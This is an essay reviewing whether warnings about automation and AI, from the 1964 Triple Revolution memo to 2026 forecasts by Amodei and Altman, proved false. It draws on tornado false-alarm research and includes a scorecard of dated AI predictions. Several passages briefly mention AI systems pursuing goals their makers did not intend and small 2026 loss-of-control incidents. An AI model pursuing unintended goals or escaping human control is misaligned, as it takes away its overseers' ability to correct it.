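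- Higgins dates the power loom's arrival in factories to around 1860 and credits it with the rise in weavers' pay that followed. But American mills had been using power looms since the 1810s, so the thirty years of stagnant pay before 1860 came after the machine arrived.
- Atkinson and Wu say that researchers at Oxford warned in 2013 that technology would destroy 47 percent of American jobs in 20 years. R Street describes the claim more accurately as 47 percent being at high risk of automation. R Street then calls it wrong, although 20 years from 2013 is 2033.
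- The Express Tribune's *Your AI panic is 200 years' old* has a columnist promising that "If one job dies, five are born." *False Alarmism* found that technology directly created about six jobs for every ten it eliminated between 2010 and 2015, and that it had not created more than it eliminated in any decade since 1850. The other new jobs came from people spending the money that technology saved them.

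None of these slips supports the forecast of mass unemployment. The more serious reply is that AI, unlike a tractor, might also do the new work that George expects to appear. In George's account, cheaper goods lead people to want other things, which so far humans have had to make. Lichtenberg (2026), *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, contrasts this with the view of the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that if companies build artificial general intelligence, labour will become "optional for the economy". Bill Beach, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told Higgins much the same thing in a friendlier tone, calling AI "a new form of labor". George answers that human wants are unlimited, but this doesn't address Korinek's point, because machines could satisfy the new wants as well. Leontief made the same objection in 1966 with his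 example of horses.

Speed is the other disputed difference. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, a recent open letter argued that AI could transform the economy on a larger scale than the Industrial Revolution did and in much less time. If the signatories are right, today's workers would not have the decades that elevator operators had to retire or find other work.

### "Technology scares have always failed"

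This argument covers much more than jobs. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington foreign-policy institute CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, has compared the fear of AI with old fears of coffee. The City A.M. column *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* treats the Luddites' fears and the claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons as the same failed argument.

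The strongest version of the argument is that serious, well-informed people have repeatedly expected a particular technology to end civilisation, and each time people learned to live with it. In a Wall Street Journal column reprinted by To Vima, the columnist gives a reason to expect this to happen again with AI. An electric switch has to work millions of times in ordinary uses before anyone puts it in a nuclear power plant, and the columnist expects people to treat AI the same way.

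The political scientist John Mueller, who has long argued that Americans exaggerate threats, gives a short history of alarmism in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). After the First World War, people expected the next one to wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells announced that the end of life was close at hand. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Alarm about Japan, China and terrorism followed, and now there is alarm about AI. Mueller also complains that someone who forecasts a 10 percent chance of extinction can claim to have been 90 percent right if it doesn't happen.

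Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, by Ben Landau-Taylor, covers similar ground in more detail. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear before 1918 that technology would destroy civilisation. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public paid little attention. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then fallout, then nuclear winter. Others feared overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

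Mueller and Landau-Taylor both quote a speech that Stanley Baldwin gave in 1932. Mueller attributes to "the British prime minister" the statement that European civilisation would be wiped out when the next war came, and links it to chemical weapons. Baldwin was a former prime minister at the time, and he was talking about aircraft. Landau-Taylor quotes the passage at length, including Baldwin's condition that if young men came to feel that the bomber was evil and should go, "the thing will be done". Mueller's quotation omits this condition, so a plea to give up the bomber reads as a flat prophecy. The forecast was wrong even with the condition, because nobody gave up the bomber and European civilisation survived the war. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

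The condition matters more elsewhere, because several items on these lists look like averted harms. Landau-Taylor says that pollution proved quite easy to deal with, as engineers developed scrubbers and lined landfills, and most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory in the 1970s. Under international rules, industry also replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments passed those laws partly because people had warned them. Mueller agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and notes that the Cold War ended because governments abandoned it. That counts against Morgenthau, who had said that nothing could be done, but not against people who warned of nuclear war to get governments to act.

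Other items on the lists are poor comparisons. Seventeenth-century critics of coffee complained about health and about sedition in coffeehouses, and did not predict the end of humanity. CSIS includes a 1964 article's claim that the world had entered an age of famine. Famines did kill many people in Bangladesh in 1974 and in Ethiopia in the 1980s, though food supplies grew faster than population overall, and governments and foundations had paid for better crops partly because they feared hunger. CSIS also includes a pundit's 2019 forecast of how deadly the next pandemic would be. The number may well have been wrong, but the forecast is a weak example of needless panic because a pandemic began within months.

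The biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s is a much better example of a false alarm. Human Progress compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It quotes Stewart Brand, once an Ehrlich supporter, who asked how many years the world has to go without ending before people accept that the reason for expecting it to end was wrong. That is a fair question for Yudkowsky, who deliberately avoids giving dates, but people can be sure Ehrlich was wrong because his predictions had dates.

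*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) takes its title from Tom Lehrer's 1959 comic song about nuclear war. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has been sceptical of AI doom since at least 2018, was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI exterminates humanity. Pinker remarks that 2027 is only weeks away. But the *AI 2027* team thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. The forecast may be badly wrong, but humanity's survival through 2027 would not be enough to show that.

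### The appetite for doom, and the money in it

Landau-Taylor focuses more on why so many past warnings caught on than on whether they were false. He describes roughly four stages. First, intellectuals notice something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, though the careful ones keep their caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists spread these scenarios without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, people gradually lose interest, and nobody announces that it is no longer expected.

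The automation scare of the 1960s fits this pattern only in part. Wiener provided the theory and the Triple Revolution committee the vivid version, but newspapers mostly attacked the committee's proposal for a guaranteed income instead of spreading its fears. The scare also faded within a few years, probably because the public saw unemployment fall rather than because it got bored. Landau-Taylor does not claim that his pattern disproves any warning. He thinks each warning should be judged on its technical merits, and that the old observation that technology keeps getting more destructive remains sound. He objects that AI's prophets jump from saying something is "possible" to saying it will happen "soon".

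A harsher version of the argument is that someone profits from the warnings. R Street thinks the media and academics have strong incentives to promote doom and face no consequences for being wrong. It has a good example in the research firm Gartner, which predicted in 2015 that automation would take a third of jobs within a decade and is now bigger than ever. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, blames the AI companies instead, arguing that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill us all because "it pays them to have the scare stories out there". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the industry. On the right, The Daily Wire argues that only a few people benefit from "AI hysteria", and a columnist in The Spectator Australia notes that the new prophets appeared just as the market for climate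 alarm collapsed.

These accusations are aimed at different people and need different evidence. A company can gain if investors believe its product is almost unlimited in power. But the order of events counts against the idea that the industry invented the fear. By Landau-Taylor's account, Yudkowsky's predictions came first and inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found their AI companies. The companies may still have found the fear useful afterwards.

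Some recent warnings are also bad advertising for AI companies. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen is unpersuaded and worries more about people using AI to hurt other people. The AI critic Gary Marcus also thinks the extinction scenario is a fantasy, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against false claims about his career and took him as a credible witness to what people inside the companies think. This is evidence that the fear is sincere, though the people who hold it could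 be wrong.

There are financial interests on both sides. Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI companies, and Lichtenberg points out that people afraid of losing their jobs would demand regulation and slow those companies' sales. He adds, correctly, that this doesn't make George's argument false. The same is true of warnings from people with a financial motive. Commercial motives also explain little about the 1960s. The memo's signers were mostly writers and activists, and the only member of the automation commission who sold computers, Thomas Watson of IBM, signed the reassuring report.

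Pinker has also argued that even well-meant doom stories may do harm. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey cannot show whether the pessimism or the wish to look after one's own came first.

### Early rather than wrong

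The Triple Revolution memo also had admirers. Martin Luther King borrowed its three revolutions for a sermon in Washington in March 1968, and advocates of a basic income have since cited it as a forerunner. Martin Ford, who has written several books on automation, is the best-known of those who treat its warning as premature. Miller and Atkinson quote him predicting that as machines take over jobs and incomes, most consumers "will lack the income necessary to drive the demand" that growth depends on, which is almost exactly the mechanism the memo described. They also quote the journalist Kevin Drum, who wrote that the Luddites weren't wrong, "just 200 years too early".

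The case for this view is that the mechanism depends on what machines can do. In 1964 a displaced worker could find another job that no machine could do, so spending recovered and the chain of losses stopped. If machines could do nearly everything, the worker would have no other job to find and the committee's reasoning would start to hold, a possibility that the events of the 1960s don't test.

But this defends only one part of the memo. The committee's claims about private jobs, productivity and demand were about the 1960s, and they were false rather than premature. Only its forecast that most people would have no conventional job could still come true. People who cite the memo as prophetic rely on that forecast and leave out the rest, much as the optimists leave out the farm workers and miners.

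People can also keep saying that a failed warning was only early, unless the warning included a date. Marshall Brain, the founder of the website How Stuff Works, expected smart robots to start arriving around 2030 and to take about half of American jobs within a decade or two, leaving something like 50 million people unemployed. If that has not happened by 2050, he will have been wrong.

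## Do repeated false alarms make people stop listening?

False alarms seem to make people respond a little less to the next warning. The effect is much weaker than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and it did not appear in one large set of surveys. Nearly all the evidence comes from weather warnings, which people hear often and can check within hours. They cannot check so quickly whether AI will abolish most jobs or escape human control.

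The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early laboratory work on this cry-wolf effect and described it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off and threatened them again, while measuring signs of fear such as heart rate. The second threat frightened them less, but the experiment didn't show whether they would also do less to protect themselves, because they had no such decision to make. People who issue warnings still worry about the effect. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) advises agencies to be transparent, because this can reduce scepticism about their warnings.

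### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people take warnings less seriously where more of them are false.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analyzes tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. It estimates that where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between places, there were 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. If false alarms cause this increase, they kill many people, but the casualty records do not show whether the victims heard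 a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast, which would be dangerous even for people who heed every warning.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the Alabama forecaster James Spann insists that a high false-alarm ratio killed people in the 2011 tornadoes. Almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham were false, but that is barely worse than the national figure, so it cannot explain why Birmingham in particular did badly.

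For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in the affected counties within a few weeks of 17 storms between 2008 and 2010, and asked 804 people what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have reacted to the latest warning. The researchers estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false alarm ratio cut the odds of taking any protective step by about 18 percent and the odds of sheltering by about 40 percent.

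These effects are large, but the 804 interviews allowed a comparison of at most 17 different false-alarm ratios, because everyone interviewed after a given storm lived in the same county. Other differences among those counties, which ranged from the Bronx to rural Oklahoma, could have produced the pattern. Only 11 percent of the households in the sample took part. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their findings.

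In the same study, 65 percent of people rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half the warnings in most of the counties were false. People's impressions did not match the real ratio or predict their behaviour. If false alarms were changing behaviour, they did so without people noticing how many there had been.

The largest study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), points the other way. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. On average, people guessed that 39 percent of the tornado warnings in their area were false, when the real figure was about 87 percent. Their guesses again had no correlation with the real ratio. But in these surveys the real ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done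 so. Each extra percentage point in their estimate was associated with about 1 percent higher odds. One possible reason is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

In the surveys, about 58 percent of respondents agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it and 55 percent said they would look for more information first. These answers are weaker evidence than the reports of past behaviour, because people may say they would do the right thing.

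The more serious problem is that almost everyone surveyed lived in a county where a very high share of tornado warnings were false. For about 30 percent of respondents, every warning over five years had been false. Lim and colleagues could therefore learn little about how people would behave if most warnings were right.

### Experiments with false alarms

An experimenter can assign false alarms at random, which avoids the difficulty of comparing counties. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) did this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, with students who played the manager of a road-maintenance company. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details.

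On each of 60 nights, the students decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 percent. Each student had a computer aid that recommended salting when the chance of frost reached a set threshold, which was 10 percent for some students and 20, 30 or 40 percent for others. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

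| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salt | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20 percent | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30 percent | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40 percent | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The best of these aids gave 45 warnings, and 29 were false alarms. When a miss is much worse than an unnecessary precaution, even a good forecaster will raise many false alarms.

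LeClerc analysed 354 students after excluding those who seemed not to take the task seriously. Those with the most alarmist aid made the worst decisions, which is a cry-wolf effect. Trust rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale as false alarms became rarer. But students followed the advice most with the two middle settings and less with the 40 percent aid, perhaps because that aid missed most of the freezing nights. People can apparently trust a forecaster more when it gives fewer false alarms and still not follow its advice.

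Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent, to avoid some false alarms, saved students an average of $16 a night, which could easily be due to chance. Telling them the probability of frost alongside the same advice saved $59 and led them to follow the advice more often. The gap in decision quality was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. But the four aids' false-alarm ratios only ranged from 53 to 68 percent, so this was a somewhat weak test of reducing false alarms. Cutting the ratio to 10 percent might have helped far more, if that were possible without missing most frosts.

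*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) used a bigger and more varied sample of 2,000 British residents, who played for real money. In each of ten seasons, players had 500 points and could offer to pay for protection against extreme weather that would wipe out all 500. Some received accurate forecasts, while others received false alarms in almost half of the first nine seasons. In the tenth season everyone's forecast was accurate, but the players did not know this.

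When a warning came in the last season, people with the history of false alarms offered an average of 305 points for protection, compared with 330 in the accurate group. The difference is about 8 percent, or 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect by statistical convention. The probability stated in the forecast mattered more than the history of errors.

The drop is small even compared with what the warnings' track record justified. Extreme weather followed about 43 percent of the alarmist system's warnings and 72 percent of the accurate system's. Players who knew these rates and cared only about their average winnings would have offered roughly 145 points less in the alarmist group, but the actual players offered 25 points less. They had only nine seasons to learn from, so some hesitation was sensible, but most of them were still listening to the warnings.

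Misses had the opposite effect, making people more careful whether or not they received a warning. A third group, whose system often failed to warn of extreme seasons, offered 349 points after a warning and 202 without one, compared with 330 and 170 in the accurate group. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected misses to undermine trust and make people respond less to warnings.

### Why the results disagree

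Studies disagree partly because some measure a county's actual false-alarm ratio and others measure the ratio its residents perceive. The two ratios were unrelated in both surveys that compared them. A study of the actual ratio can therefore find an effect while a study of the perceived ratio finds none, as in Trainor's interviews, without either being wrong.

People can also learn about false alarms far more efficiently in the laboratory than in daily life. In both experiments, players saw the outcome after every decision. Tornado warnings are rarer, and the US National Weather Service does not tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. The southeastern counties in Lim's surveys had an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years. A resident who slept through some of these and was at work during others has little to learn from, so the effect should be weaker outside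 the laboratory.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them thought the forecasters had lied. About 7 percent described a siren test or a malfunction. Someone who hears that a tornado lifted off the ground two miles away may well consider the warning correct, even though it counts as false in official statistics.

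The reason for a false alarm seems to matter. LeClerc cites research that found car drivers tolerate false alarms better when they can see what caused them, and hurricane research that suggests most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again. A siren that goes off by mistake is harder to forgive. In the science magazine Nautilus, a woman in Carnation, a Washington town below a dam, says that after repeated false alarms from the dam's siren, she would still panic, but she would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. Many people in Lim's surveys also said they would check before acting. Checking first is often reasonable, but not if the dam has failed.

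The experiments are the best evidence that the cry-wolf effect exists, because random assignment rules out differences between counties as the cause. They suggest the effect is small. The much larger estimates from casualty data and Trainor's interviews probably also reflect other differences between the places.

### Forecasts of doom

Warnings of catastrophe give people even less to learn from. Rode and Fischbeck argue in *Apocalypse now?* (2021) that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and are "observed only in their failure". They collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of these had passed their dates without the predicted disaster.

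All 48 expired forecasts were wrong, but a list of expired forecasts of the end of civilisation can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to compile it if one had come true. The failures still show that the forecasters who set those dates were overconfident. They are much weaker evidence about whether the climate is warming dangerously, since most climate scientists never predicted a date for the apocalypse.

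Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts which mentioned uncertainty got less attention online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. The public therefore hears mostly from the forecasters who are most confident and most likely to be embarrassed. Rode and Fischbeck also argue that scientists damage their own credibility when they try to appear unanimous. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how audiences react, because they studied forecasts and online attention.

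LeClerc showed climate projections to 784 readers of a weather blog. Some read that temperatures would rise by 3 degrees Fahrenheit, and others were also told there was a 90 percent chance that the rise would be between 2 and 4 degrees. Those who saw the range trusted the projection slightly more. The difference was small, and weather-blog readers are an unusual group, but it suggests that admitting uncertainty doesn't reduce trust, even when nobody can check the forecast for decades.

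But probabilities may be much less helpful when the danger is rare. In another of LeClerc's road-salting experiments, 286 students had to prepare for a night with a small chance of extreme cold. A special salt treatment cost $2,000 and would prevent $12,000 in damage if the cold came, so it was worth buying if the chance was at least 17 percent. The chance was 10, 17, 24 or 31 percent, depending on the student. Of the students who saw the probability, 19 percent bought the treatment, compared with 55 percent of those who saw only the predicted temperature.

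A third group saw how much greater the odds of extreme cold were than on a typical winter night, and 70 percent of them bought the treatment. When the chance of extreme cold was 31 percent, 91 percent of this group bought it, compared with 29 percent of those who saw the probability. The comparison also led people to buy the treatment when they didn't need it. When the chance was only 10 percent, 41 percent bought it.

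### The year-2000 bug and the 2009 flu

There is less evidence on how false alarms affect audiences when the warnings are large and costly, and it is often unclear whether the alarm was false. In the 1990s, for example, engineers warned that many old computer programs, which stored years as two digits, would read the year as 1900 on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion worldwide on repairs. Little went wrong, and many people now remember the warning as a hoax.

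The Y2K bug was a real fault. A computer in Sheffield that had not been properly fixed got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Engineers found and repaired many similar errors before 2000, preventing further harm. But Italy and some other countries prepared much less than the United States and Britain and also had few problems. This suggests that the wealthy countries that spent the most overspent, although the countries that prepared less also had fewer old systems and could use software that American companies had already repaired.

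The 2009 flu warnings were only partly a false alarm. The World Health Organization correctly declared a pandemic in June, but the virus turned out to be milder than officials had feared. British planners had prepared for as many as 65,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case, but the official count came to fewer than 500. Worldwide, laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that the true number was between about 150,000 and 575,000. Vaccines came too late in most countries to explain the low death toll.

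In 2009, France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. The following winter, seasonal flu vaccination among French people in high-risk groups fell from about 60 percent to about 52 percent, and it kept falling for several years. This looks like the cry-wolf effect, but it could also be a reaction to the campaign itself, since it was expensive and many French people distrusted the new vaccine and suspected that drug companies had influenced the government.

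### Worry about AI

The public has so far shown little sign of growing tired of warnings about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults in March, 70 percent thought advances in AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Among people with jobs, 30 percent were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent.

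These changes are well outside the margin of error, but people can become more worried about AI without trusting those who warn about it. The share of Americans who had used AI to research something also rose over the same period, from 37 to 51 percent, and these users may have formed their own opinions of what it could do.

About half of the people in the poll said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8 percent said it was slower. From their point of view, the forecasts they had heard were more often too cautious than too alarming. If they react like the players in Hembach-Stunden's experiment, these surprises will make them more receptive to warnings.

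The oldest group was the least pessimistic about jobs. Of people born between 1928 and 1945, who were young adults or children during the automation scare of the 1960s, 57 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 81 percent of those born after 1996. Their memories of that scare are probably not the main reason, because most of them have retired and half said they knew hardly anything about AI.

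Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and found that 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, though voters did not see an immediate threat. Similarly, in the Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent expected fewer jobs, but only 30 percent of workers worried about their own. People who believe a warning but expect the harm to fall on someone else may not do much about it. In the tornado surveys, the most common reason for not taking shelter was that people did not think the storm was a threat.

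In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But a test of the cry-wolf effect would show people an AI forecast that had expired or proved exaggerated and then measure how they responded to the next one. Neither these experiments nor the polls did this, although some AI leaders have already retreated from forecasts that such a test could use.

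### From tornadoes to AI

People who stop heeding tornado sirens have usually heard the same siren fail several times. Those who dismiss a warning about AI and jobs because the Triple Revolution committee was wrong in 1964 have mostly just read about that failure, and the new warning comes from different people. Dismissing it means reasoning by analogy, and the tornado research doesn't show whether such analogies change many minds. None of the studies followed the same people for decades, either, so they can't test Landau-Taylor's claim that audiences lose interest after twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe.

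The research suggests that people's impression of a forecaster's record may have little to do with the record itself. In Trainor's interviews, people who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever their county's actual false alarm ratio. If the same is true of AI, people who distrust technology companies or safety campaigners will remember many failures, and people who trust them will remember few. Publishing an accurate list of failures might not change either group's opinion much.

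Acting on AI warnings would also mean giving up more. Lim's participants mostly felt relief and gratitude after a false tornado warning, because they had lost only some time in the basement. Limits on AI would cost companies a lot of money and might deprive everyone of some of the technology's benefits, which makes them more like France's unused vaccines. Officials and executives decide on such limits, and none of these studies tested how they respond after a false alarm.

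LeClerc's finding about rare events may be the most awkward for people who warn of an AI catastrophe. They often state their fear as a probability of 10 percent or so. This is honest, but in his experiment, stating a probability was the least effective way to get people to protect themselves against a rare danger. Comparing the danger with an ordinary night worked better because he had about a hundred years of temperature records to draw on. There is no such record of how often new technologies have escaped human control.

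## How have warnings about AI itself fared so far?

Most AI forecasts whose deadlines have passed were wrong, usually because the forecaster expected too much too soon. Since about 2020, forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, while still expecting it to take jobs faster than it has. Most warnings that people could lose control of AI have no date, but some small incidents of that kind happened in 2026.

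In the table, a forecast has failed if the event did not happen by the deadline, even if it happened later.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Failed, 30 years early |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | Still untrue of much physical work | Failed |
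| Marvin Minsky, 1970: a machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | No such machine existed by then | Failed |
| Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, 2013: 47 percent of American jobs are at high risk of automation | About 2023 to 2033 | Employment has grown | Pending |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Radiologists are in short supply | Failed |
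| Los Angeles Times, 2016: robots could replace 1.7 million truckers | 2026 | A small number of driverless trucks | Failed |
| Elon Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 | Failed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code | September 2025 | True of many teams at his own company by October 2025 | Partly right |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs | 2030 | Employers hire fewer young people in exposed jobs | Pending |
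| Larry Fink, 2026: graduates could face their highest unemployment in years | Summer 2026 | No significant rise | Failed |
| *AI 2027* team, 2025: AI will outdo the best human programmers | March 2027 | Progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario | Pending |
| Norbert Wiener, 1960: machines may pursue goals we did not intend, too fast for us to stop them | None | Has happened on a small scale | Partly right |
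| OpenAI, 2019: people could misuse the language model GPT-2 | None | Little misuse of GPT-2, much more of later models | Partly right |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023: AI poses a risk of extinction | None | Not applicable | Cannot be scored |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026: over 10 percent chance that AI causes extinction | 2036 | Not applicable | Pending |

### The 47 percent, the radiologists and the truckers

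In 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne published *The Future of Employment*. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on these judgments, using ratings of how far each occupation relied on skills that were hard to automate, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. About 47 percent of American workers were in occupations that scored above 70 percent.

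Frey and Osborne thought employers might be able to automate these jobs over "perhaps a decade or two", but they expressly declined to estimate how many would actually be automated. The United States has added more than 20 million jobs since 2013, so anyone who misread the paper as a forecast that half of all jobs would vanish will probably turn out to be wrong.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) ranked occupations by how likely they were to be automatable, and for office work the ranking has held up poorly. It gave application software developers and writers a 4 percent chance each, on the grounds that both jobs need originality. Programming and writing were among the first things that large language models did well.

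Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI tools for reading scans, and some match specialists on particular findings. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chip maker Nvidia, says radiology jobs have grown about 20 percent over the past few years, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗* (2026), a Chinese news report. Huang has a commercial reason to stress this, but the shortage of radiologists is well known.

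Radiologists do much more than read images. They also talk to other doctors and decide which scans a patient needs, and faster reading lets hospitals order more scans. Following Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have made the shortage worse. He told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

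The trucking forecast came from a Los Angeles Times headline the same year, when start-ups were demonstrating self-driving lorries on motorways. Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, nine years into the decade the forecast covered. The United States had about 2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, more than when the story appeared.

### Amodei, Altman and entry-level office work

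In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*). He also warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment in the same period. The jobs forecast has a number and a date, so it is far easier to check than the Triple Revolution memo, though the word "could" leaves Amodei some room if it fails.

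He has since softened his tone. *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that he said in May 2026 that even if AI automated 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent would create new demand for people. In June he wrote that he had issued the warning to help policymakers prepare and that lasting unemployment was still a risk, but he did not withdraw the forecast.

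Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Sydney conference by video in May 2026 that his company had been "roughly right" about the technology since it launched ChatGPT in 2022 but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects (Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026)). He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this". He said he had underrated how much people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his messages under the label "Sam's AI", then gone back to answering some himself.

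People sometimes quote this as an admission that the danger has passed, but Altman added that the risk "still may" materialise. In October he was still predicting that AI would upend jobs (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*). He cited no figures, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the labour market. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. If AI companies warn of job losses to make their products look powerful, as some critics think, they may also reassure people when investors and voters grow nervous.

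Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, made the forecast with the shortest deadline. He worried in 2026 that the year's college graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) checked this against the government's monthly household survey, using people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Graduate unemployment always rises by nearly two percentage points in summer, so the paper compared June, July and August with the same months in earlier years. Graduate unemployment did not rise unusually in 2026, either in absolute terms or compared with older graduates and young people without degrees.

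The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, the same gap the Triple Revolution committee complained about. When Fairlie and Wu included these people, the rate was nearly two points higher, but they again found no significant increase in 2026.

### The labour market in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The Labor Department also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4 percent. The economist Guy Berger calculates 4.03 percent, the lowest since January 2025, and advises against reading much into one month's job count (*BLS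 Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026).

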